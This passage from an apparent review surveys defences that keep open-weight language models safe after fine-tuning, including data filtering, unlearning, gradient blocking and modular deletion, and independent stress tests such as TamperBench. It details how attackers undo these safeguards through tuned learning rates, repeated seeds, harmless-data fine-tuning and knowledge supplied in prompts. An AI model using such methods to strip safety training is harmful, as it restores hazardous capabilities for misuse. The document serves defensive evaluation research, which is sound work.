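They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks with 10% harmful examples in the data. The average harmful score was 70.7 without a defence and 5.7 with eight anchors. Average task performance was 78.1 without the defence and 78.2 with it, and training was 7% slower. When harmful examples made up 30% of the data for one of the tasks, the score with the defence was still only 7.3. Even a single anchor reduced the harmful score to about 6, probably because the final states for different harmful requests lie close together.

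Applying the penalty at the final layer gave a harmful score of 5.8, compared with 55.9 at layer 30 of the model's 32. With the penalty at layer 30, the last two layers could still learn to turn a safe-looking state into a harmful answer.

The result is impressive for companies that run fine-tuning for customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the penalty out. The penalty is also only a soft constraint, and it acts on the state from which the model picks the first word of its answer, so it influences later words only indirectly. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't protect against jailbreaks that don't change the weights.

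### Blocking the gradient

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to build the protection into the released model. They add two layers after the last ordinary one. The first computes

O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h,

where h is the internal state, written as a row of numbers. They choose W so that hW is close to zero for a set of known harmful examples. Every term in this layer's gradient contains hW or hWᵀ, so the gradient for those examples nearly vanishes. The second layer undoes the distortion and restores h, which leaves the model's answers unchanged.

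But the second layer also undoes the effect on the gradient. Two layers that together return h unchanged also pass the gradient back unchanged, by the chain rule. For example, if h is a single number and W = 1, the first layer computes h³ and the second takes the cube root. At h = 0.1, their slopes are 0.03 and about 33.3, and the product is 1. In general, the gradient is unchanged unless hWhᵀ is exactly zero, which Huang and colleagues report almost never happens in their setup.

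The blocking must therefore come from another part of the practical version, a gate that computes ‖hW‖/‖h‖ and sets the gradient to zero when this ratio is below a threshold. The gate affects only training, and the added layers don't change the model's answers, so anyone able to delete both could remove the protection without changing those answers. Huang and colleagues assume that attackers can't do this, because most of the weights are open but the provider protects a small part, for instance by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computations. They discuss how merging might work but present the method as a mechanism, not a finished product.

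Under that assumption, the share of successful attacks was the same before and after harmful fine-tuning for two models and three datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B on the BeaverTails data, it stayed at 3.5%, compared with 78% for the unprotected model. But the threshold had been set so that the gate blocked all the harmful reference examples, and the attacker's data came from those examples. For two of the datasets, the same 100 examples were used to build the layer and to attack it. A model that receives no gradient doesn't change, so these results confirm that the gate works but are little evidence of how it would handle harmful data the developer hasn't seen.

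Other harmful examples from the same source also tended to have low ratios, which suggests that the gate offers some protection against examples outside the reference set. But if a few harmful examples get through, large enough updates can break the gate for the rest. The gate also blocks some safe examples, so a harmless customer's model would learn nothing from them. On BeaverTails, it blocked 21% of safe examples for Qwen3-14B and 31% for Llama-3.1-8B, but it blocked none on the other two datasets.

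### Freezing weights in different coordinates

Customers who want to keep a model's safety behaviour can use methods that require their cooperation. A simple one is to freeze the weights that matter most for safety and train the others. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that this fails when safety depends on combinations of weights. Suppose it depends on the sum a + b of two weights. Freezing a doesn't protect the sum, because b can still change. Instead, we can represent the two weights by their sum and difference, then freeze the sum and train only the difference.

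Their method, WSR-Tune, looks for such coordinates in each weight matrix W:

1. Run the model on harmful requests with safe refusals, and collect the inputs to the layer in a matrix H.
2. Factor HHᵀ as UΣUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the inputs vary along them.
3. Rewrite the weights as W̃ = WU.
4. Measure how strongly the safety loss depends on each entry of W̃, and freeze the top 10%.
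5. Fine-tune the other entries on the new task.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The attack rate is the average over direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

| Fine-tuning method | Attack success | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights free | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Important weights frozen, original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
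| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Freezing the important weights produced most of the improvement. The new coordinates lowered the attack rate by another 2.3 points but also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so the case for them is weaker here than the paper's argument suggests. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, WSR-Tune had a lower attack rate than ordinary fine-tuning (1.4% versus 10.0%) and higher accuracy (49.6% versus 45.9%). The improvement was smaller on newer models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack rate was 2.7% with WSR-Tune and 3.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

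WSR-Tune could suit a careful customer with harmless data. It requires only a set of safety examples and a one-time calculation before training. Kim and colleagues' main experiments don't include fine-tuning on harmful data. WSR-Tune leaves 90% of the coordinates free, and Lu and colleagues' test with random subspaces suggests that harmful fine-tuning would still undo the model's safety behavior by changing only those.

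## Models that never learned the harmful knowledge

A developer can try to keep harmful knowledge out of a model's weights, whereas simulating attacks, flattening the loss and freezing weights all aim to protect a model that may still contain it. If the model never learned the knowledge, fine-tuning cannot restore it, and anyone who wants it there must teach it to the model.

Leaving hazardous knowledge out of a model allows an unusually strong guarantee against accidental damage. Let K be the answer to some hazardous question, and suppose that the released weights M and the fine-tuning data D, taken together, carry no information about K. Fine-tuning computes the new weights from M, D and some random numbers, so the new weights carry no information about K either, and the model's answer can be no better than a guess. This holds for any optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. The adaptation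 class therefore covers every recipe whose data lack the knowledge, which includes most customers' harmless fine-tuning. The assumption can fail because filters miss some hazardous material and a capable model can work out some hazardous answers from ordinary science.

Because an attacker can put the missing knowledge into D, the developer can guarantee only that supplying it will take a certain amount of data, computing and expertise, not that a safeguard will hold.

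### Hidden or absent

A model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge may lack the knowledge or merely fail to show it. To distinguish these cases, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave an attacker some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, chosen so that nobody could guess the remaining facts from them. The attacker fine-tuned the model on these facts and tested it on the others. Any accuracy regained on the other facts must come from the weights, because the training data did not contain them. With the unlearning methods of the time, the attack recovered 88% of the model's original accuracy.

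Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks undid RMU on Zephyr-7B, which points to the same conclusion. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest a flaw in some tests of unlearning. Researchers often teach a model new facts by fine-tuning and then try to remove them, which may make a method look more robust than it is on facts learned in pretraining (the first stage of training, on general text).

A model that behaves just like one that never learned something may still have that knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until their outputs hardly differed. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third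 model, trained from random weights to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

The two imitators gave nearly the same answers, so testing their answers before release could not have distinguished them. To show that knowledge is absent, a developer needs a record of how the model was trained or a serious attempt to bring the knowledge back.

### Filtering the training data

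The most direct method is to remove the relevant documents before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology related to biological weapons, with a filter in two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A simple search then looked for these terms in every training document and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
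2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the flagged documents and rejected those it judged hazardous.

The classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their "strong filter" removed every document the keyword search had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The "weak filter" was the same in the main phase, but it used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of documents there.

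Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, where the model rated each answer separately without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored at about chance. On multiple choice they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text, lowered scores further. Filtering did not visibly harm general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

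The filtered models' hazardous knowledge also stayed the same after fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as expected from the information argument. The same fine-tuning quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. The filtering result is probably the best in the field for a developer worried about the effects of customers' harmless fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous biology documents for two passes, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after pretraining. But the reported curves average four runs at a single learning rate, and an attacker would use the most effective training setup available. With a slightly higher learning rate, Rosati and colleagues later brought the strongly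 filtered model above 60% on the WMDP biology questions in only about 126 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a large number either. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone able to run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They expect good data to be the real obstacle, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure gives some idea of what expertise costs, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how the effort put into such data relates to an attack's success.

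They also had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents to include errors, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This hardly slowed relearning, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions.

### Knowledge in the prompt

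A model can use information it never learned if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that are hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the abstract of the relevant paper. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

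How much this weakness matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can find the dangerous text with a search engine could read it without the model, so the model adds less. The model could still help them understand the text, combine it with other sources or apply it, and filtering doesn't reduce those abilities. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from the weakness by giving trusted users access to a database of sensitive documents and withholding it from everyone else.

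AI companies also filter training data, but publish little about it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut the model's margin above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved its useful abilities. Most of that margin remained, so the model still had some of the harmful knowledge. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

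### Distilling an unlearned model

Filtering training data can't help a model that has already been trained. A possible remedy is the method behind Lee and colleagues' third model, which applies ordinary unlearning first and then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the result (distillation). The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so knowledge that those outputs don't reveal mostly isn't passed on. In tests on unlearning Korean and on unlearning multiplication and division, the distilled models relearned the material much more slowly than the models that were only unlearned, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

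A distilled model can only be as good as its teacher. RMU left its arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep, and 6.8% on multiplication and division, which it was meant to forget. A method that pushes the model's predictions toward a uniform distribution did better on both, leaving 80% and 1.3%. Distillation gave less protection when the RMU model was the teacher.

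Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one. They call this UNDO, for "unlearn, noise, distill on outputs". If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise of the size normally used to start training, the copy begins at

(1 − α)θ + αβN.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains noise at 6% of the usual size. The copy then learns to imitate the undamaged model until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the abilities to be kept, or until the data run out. More damage makes relearning harder, but the repair then takes more computation. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly linearly with computation, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, whereas arithmetic needed about 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness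 of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering needs them for all of it.

The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made the unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge more resistant to relearning, but it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original model was trained on. They may be right, but the method's main advantage remains unproven outside small models.

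### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Both filtering and distillation give the developer a model without the harmful knowledge. Some developers would also like a version that has it, for example for vetted biologists, without paying for a second training run. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a technique that controls which weights each piece of training data can change. The developer directs sensitive data to a chosen region of the network and then deletes that region.

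Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied an improved version to biology in a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. Some of the other articles passed through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained all the weights as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

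Its main advantage over filtering is that it still works when some of the data is unlabelled. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, a leak of 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have let all 144 million tokens through.

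In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small module for each sensitive subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A provider can switch on any combination for a given user, and a developer who publishes the weights can delete the modules first. Switching them off would not be enough, because anyone with the weights could switch them on again. In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting the modules withstood a short relearning attack about as well as filtering did, while the same attack mostly reversed ordinary unlearning.

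Roland and colleagues measure what a model knows as the fraction of normal training that would have produced the same loss. With half the labels missing, the model without its modules scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for data filtering. The 0.60 is still well above zero because, at this size, much of what a model learns from virology papers is general scientific English, which it can also learn from other text.

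### The cost of teaching afresh

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the matching unfiltered model needed about 1/30 as much.

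These factors measure how much knowledge the model lacks before an attack. An attacker doesn't have to supply all of it, because the model has already learned English and a good deal of biology. To match the unfiltered model's loss on medical text, the attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after word-level removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering as after RMU.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. The table compares their largest model with the Wikipedia model of Shilov and colleagues by how much text on the removed subject an attacker needed to reach an unfiltered model's loss.

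| | Shilov and colleagues, biology | Glarou and Jaggi, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 254 million | 1,030 million |
| RMU | 13 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens (applied after filtering) |
| Document filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Reserved weights, then deleted | 92 million | not tested |
| Filtering with suppression | not tested | 2.09 million |

The two results for document filtering differ by a factor of more than 800, probably because the attacks differed as well as the models. Glarou and Jaggi used whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest. Each step in the attack by Shilov and colleagues used 260,000 tokens of biology, more than Glarou and Jaggi's entire attack on the filtered model. The number of tokens needed to teach a model the missing knowledge therefore means little without the training details, and the lowest number anyone has found is the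 relevant one. By that standard, little text is needed, since 0.10 million tokens is about the length of a novel.

A model can also match the average loss on medical articles more easily than it can learn particular facts, because much of the loss comes from vocabulary and style. This may partly explain why *Deep Ignorance*, which tested models' answers to questions, found resistance to fine-tuning over hundreds of millions of tokens.

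Evidence on whether filtering works better in larger models is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering leaves larger models further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and Roland and colleagues found the same from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with a single run at each of the two largest sizes. But the amount of data needed to teach models the missing knowledge has not grown as fast as the pretraining data. Between Glarou and Jaggi's smallest and largest models, the pretraining data grew about ninefold, while the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell from 0.13 to 0.10 million. With suppression, the number rose from 0.39 to 2.09 million but fell as a share of the pretraining data, from about 0.017% to 0.010%. Roland and colleagues found that larger models recovered less in their relearning attack, but they used the same 0.5 million tokens at every size, which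 was a smaller fraction of the larger models' training data.

None of these experiments used a model with more than 6.9 billion parameters. A much larger model may learn more from the few harmful documents that a filter misses, and may be better at working out what the removed documents would have taught it.

### Facts, refusals and skills

Filtering works best for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why it worked for hazardous biology when earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had disappointing results. They also tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful content, which did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A model does not need rare facts to insult someone or attempt a harmful request.

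A model also has to learn to refuse, and leaving out data can't teach it that. Filtering may make refusal easier or harder to teach. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on data with medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the first model had simply learned to recognise unfamiliar words. This would make its refusals rather coarse, and the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Later fine-tuning could presumably remove these refusals like any others, but the model would then have little medical knowledge to give.

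Honesty is even harder to secure by leaving out training data, because no set of documents contains dishonesty in the way that some contain virology, and a model that had never read about lying would be bad at recognising it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a method, tested on models of up to 8 billion parameters, that collects unintended behaviour in a removable add-on while the model learns by trial and error. Removing the add-on removes the unintended behaviour learned in that round of training, but a later round that rewards the same behaviour could teach it again. An attacker would not need secret data to do this.

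Broad skills are hard to leave out of a model because their harmful and useful versions overlap. Medicine and biology are fairly easy to separate, yet suppressing medical knowledge still does some damage elsewhere. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppression raised the loss on correct answers by 4.09 for medical questions, 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for general subjects. Cybersecurity would be much harder. A filter can remove papers about attacks, but a model that programs well enough to find and fix a software flaw already has most of what it needs to exploit one.

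## Independent stress tests of protected models

Most of the results so far come from the teams that built the defences, and developers are badly placed to find weaknesses in their own methods. They tend to test the attacks they had in mind while designing the defence, and they have more reason to keep improving the defence than the attack. Casper and colleagues, some of whom have built defences themselves, write that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. The best result Casper's team knows of from outside testers is resistance to several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from the difference in units, since 10,000 examples make only about 300 steps at 32 examples per step. But the TAR preprint claimed resistance to 5,000 steps.

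A guarantee covers every adaptation in its class, so one successful attack refutes it, but even a hundred failed attacks don't prove it.

### Two defences tested again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that makes a model's internal representations of harmful text resemble random noise. They chose these two because the developers had stated clearly what each should withstand. They also consulted the developers to make sure they were testing the methods correctly.

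RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code presented the examples in the same order every time and had no other randomness, so every repeat of the test gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the same model, code, data and settings but shuffled the examples, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack.

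TAR gave a similar result. Its developers had reported that two attacks left accuracy on the WMDP biology questions at the level of guessing, and that a third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each passed 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. For both defences, the published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers had reported genuine results that happened to be favourable.

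Suppose an attack succeeds in 30% of runs. A developer who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker who runs it five times has an 83% chance of at least one success. Even five failures in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that the attack succeeds less than about 45% of the time.

The random seed matters for harmless fine-tuning too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions, five times for each dataset, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, though randomness in how it generated its answers added to the spread. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful with every seed, so the choice of seed doesn't explain the basic effect. But the nine-point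 difference is larger than the improvement from some defences. The new coordinates in WSR-Tune, for example, lowered the attack rate on one model by 2.3 points.

### Code, questions and harmless data

Other details of the tests also affected the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library, the attacks on RepNoise and TAR became more reliable, and RepNoise no longer gave any visible protection. They also found mistakes in RepNoise's original test. The attack in that test trained the model partly on meaningless filler, and about three quarters of the test questions also appeared in the data used to build and attack the defence. With TAR, a small change in how the learning rate varied over time made an attack that had sometimes failed work consistently.

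Even the wording around a question could change the result. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the WMDP biology questions in the standard format, which reads the answer from the probabilities of the four option letters. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its written answers. The model had kept much of the knowledge, but the standard test didn't detect it. A later version of TAR no longer had this weakness, but it responded badly to harmless biology questions.

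The most telling tests of invariance used harmless data. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples selected from Alpaca largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on the biology text it was meant to retain largely restored its score on the hazardous questions. These results show that neither defence had removed what it was meant to remove. They don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning would undo either defence, because the datasets were not random samples of what customers use. Qi and colleagues recommend this kind of test for any claim that a model has unlearned something.

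In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team included developers of several of the methods, so it was not wholly independent. They followed the engineering principle of testing a structure under greater loads than anyone expects it to bear. Unlearning lowered the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 70% to between 24% and 32%. After the most effective change to the weights or internal activations, seven of the eight models scored between 57% and 71%. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 steps.

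TAR was the exception, with 36%. But it scored 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the untreated model, and Che and colleagues found that its writing was often not fluent. They therefore consider its resistance unremarkable.

### How narrowly to state a claim

Averaging results over many attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The TAR preprint reported an average over 28 "adversaries", most of which were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Qi and colleagues point out that the most effective attack, which TAR's developers had also found, accounted for only two of the 28. Adding more failed attacks would improve the average without making the model safer.

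Qi and colleagues point to the ratings of burglary-resistant safes as a better example to follow. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A comparable claim about a language model would specify the class of adaptations it covers and give the worst result over several seeds.

Qi and colleagues advise first stating whether a defence is meant to withstand harmless fine-tuning, a limited set of attacks or any attack at all. Within that scope, testers should design attacks for the particular defence, because a standard attack may miss its weak point. They should also use well-tested training code and check for damage to other abilities and safeguards. If the scope is too large to test properly, the developer should narrow the claim. Qi and colleagues stress that a narrow claim, such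 as protection against harmless fine-tuning, can still be worth making.

This advice is sound but hard to follow. Casper and colleagues note that testing every combination of settings would take too much computing power, and that nobody yet knows which tests are redundant. A developer testing ten learning rates, ten datasets, five training methods and five seeds would need 2,500 runs to cover every combination.

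### TamperBench

A shared set of tests at least keeps developers from each using different ones. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench for this purpose and tested 21 models with nine kinds of tampering. Two were harmless fine-tuning, six were harmful fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal representations as it ran. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 settings to find the one that made the model most harmful.

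The search accepted settings only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than 10% of its value before the attack. Without this limit, the search could select a model that complied with every request but was too damaged to be useful. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

StrongREJECT scores harm from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. At least one attack produced a score above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. Unprotected models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The choice among the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning mattered little, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.84. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as vulnerable.

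Five of the 21 were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and only two of these did noticeably better than the original:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst case over all attacks | Average after harmless fine-tuning | MMLU-Pro before any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.88 | 0.35 | about 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.26 | about 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | not stated | about 0.18 |

TAR had the lowest worst-case StrongREJECT score, 0.12 below the unprotected model's, but it had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before any attack. StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing answers, so some of TAR's apparent resistance may be due to its reduced capability. CRL, which trains a model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart, did no better than the unprotected model under harmful fine-tuning, but somewhat better under harmless fine-tuning. Two of CRL's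 developers also worked on TamperBench. The figures for harmless fine-tuning come from the most damaging settings in the search, so a typical customer's fine-tuning would probably do less harm.

TAR's measured advantage also depends on which model grades the answers. The scores in the table come from GPT-4o-mini. Hossain and colleagues repeated the grading with a smaller model trained for the task. With this second grader, TAR's average score across harmful attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.70 for CRL and 0.76 for the unprotected model. The order is the same as in the table, but TAR's lead is much larger.

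Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the settings from the original papers. Four, including SDD and Booster, changed the average score under harmful attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The other two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet the attacks still made the models harmful.

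Outside testers can also be unfair to a defence. Hossain and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data did as much damage as CTRL, so the damage may come from the settings or the data rather than the method. T-Vaccine's developers measured ability only after further fine-tuning on a task, so they may not have designed the model for use before that.

The most encouraging results came from a weaker attack that used few steps and a small share of harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings against this attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 on both models to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B and 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of the two defences they tuned. There is therefore some support for the claim that Booster protects Qwen3-8B against brief fine-tuning on slightly contaminated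 data, but it does not make the model tamper-resistant.

TamperBench mostly concerns fine-tuning, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that protected models can also fail without any training. Even perfect invariance to fine-tuning would therefore not protect a model against every change.

### Ten defences at different learning rates

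TamperBench tested only whether models refuse, so its results don't apply to models that lack the harmful knowledge. Rosati and colleagues included such a model when they compared ten earlier defences with SpecDef, their own method. They fine-tuned each model on hazardous biology at up to five learning rates, stopping when its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions passed 60% or after about 510 steps. The table shows three-run averages at the learning rates that worked best and worst for the attacker.

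| Defence | Accuracy before the attack | Steps to 60% at the best rate | Result at the worst rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 48% | 10 | 60% after 93 steps |
| ELM | 20% | 20 | 60% after 120 steps |
| RMU | 26% | 23 | 56% after 510 steps |
| Representation rerouting | 25% | 23 | about 60% after 300 steps |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 | 47% after 510 steps |
| SimNPO | 34% | 30 | 50% after 510 steps |
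| NPO | 28% | 40 | 51% after 510 steps |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | 43 | 46% after 510 steps |
| Gradient difference | 23% | 50 | 44% after 510 steps |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 31% after 510 steps |
| Filtered training data | 41% | 126 | 48% after 510 steps |

The results depended heavily on the learning rate. At the worst rate for the attacker, TAR's accuracy hardly rose in 510 steps, and a tester who tried only that rate would have called the defence a success. At the best rate, its accuracy passed 60% in 66 steps. The rate also affects the ranking, since TAR is the most resistant model by the last column, but the filtered model is the most resistant by the column before it.

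The filtered model took the most steps to reach 60% at its best rate, even though it started closest, at 41%. It needed to gain only 19 percentage points, whereas ELM started at 20% and needed 40. Over 126 steps, the filtered model gained about a sixth of a point per step on average, compared with half a point for TAR and more than two points for ELM. Step counts alone therefore understate how slowly the filtered model learned.

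The higher starting score is also a drawback, because someone can get more correct answers from the model without attacking it. Some of those answers may not reflect knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on these questions, so a model that knows nothing about the subject could still reach 41% by using such patterns. A model that scores 20% does worse than guessing, which suggests that unlearning has disturbed its ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Its first gains under attack may come partly from recovering that ability rather than from relearning biology.

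Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that different starting scores could distort a comparison of speed, but answer that all the earlier defences eventually reach the target. This shows that the defences fail, but not which one lasts longest. A fairer comparison would track each model's gain on questions that nobody can answer from the wording of the options.

The filtered model's lead is uncertain for two other reasons. It is a different model with its own training history, so the filter may not be the only cause of its learning speed. Rosati and colleagues also tested it at only two of the five learning rates, because its unfiltered counterpart hardly learns at the lower ones. The higher of the two was the highest in the comparison and much more effective than the other, so an even higher rate might have needed fewer than 126 steps.

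This comparison isn't fully independent, since poor results for earlier defences make SpecDef look better. But Rosati and several co-authors also developed RepNoise, which did no better than most of the other earlier defences. The results also agree with those of Che and colleagues, who found that most unlearning methods failed quickly and that TAR lasted longer.

### One score for safety and ability

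Measuring steps to a fixed target leaves out what happens to the model's other abilities along the way. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combine the two in a single score. They test a model every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning and compute

safety × ability,

where safety is one minus accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and ability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The "tamper resistance integral" is the area under this curve. The published values are below 1, so they appear to be averages over the length of the attack.

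Multiplying safety by ability at each moment prevents a model from getting credit for being safe and useful at different times. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless during the first half of an attack, and fully capable but unsafe during the second. Its average safety and average ability are both 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give 0.25, while the integral of the moment-by-moment product is zero.

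Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models. Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special defence, came first with 0.358. Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 with latent adversarial training and 0.297 with representation rerouting, compared with 0.316 for the unprotected Llama 3.1 8B. TAR came last with 0.145 (the paper's text gives 0.161). TAR averaged 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on ability.

The small differences in this ranking mean little. Each test used 100 questions, so a single accuracy figure near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. Latent adversarial training leads the unprotected model by only 0.005, and the unprotected model is a slightly newer version of Llama than the protected ones.

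The score can also be higher for a mediocre model than for a more capable one. An unprotected model that gets half the answers right on every test, including the one on hazardous biology, scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it improved to 90% on every test, its score would fall to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This makes it hard to compare models with different levels of general knowledge, and may help explain why a small unprotected model came first.

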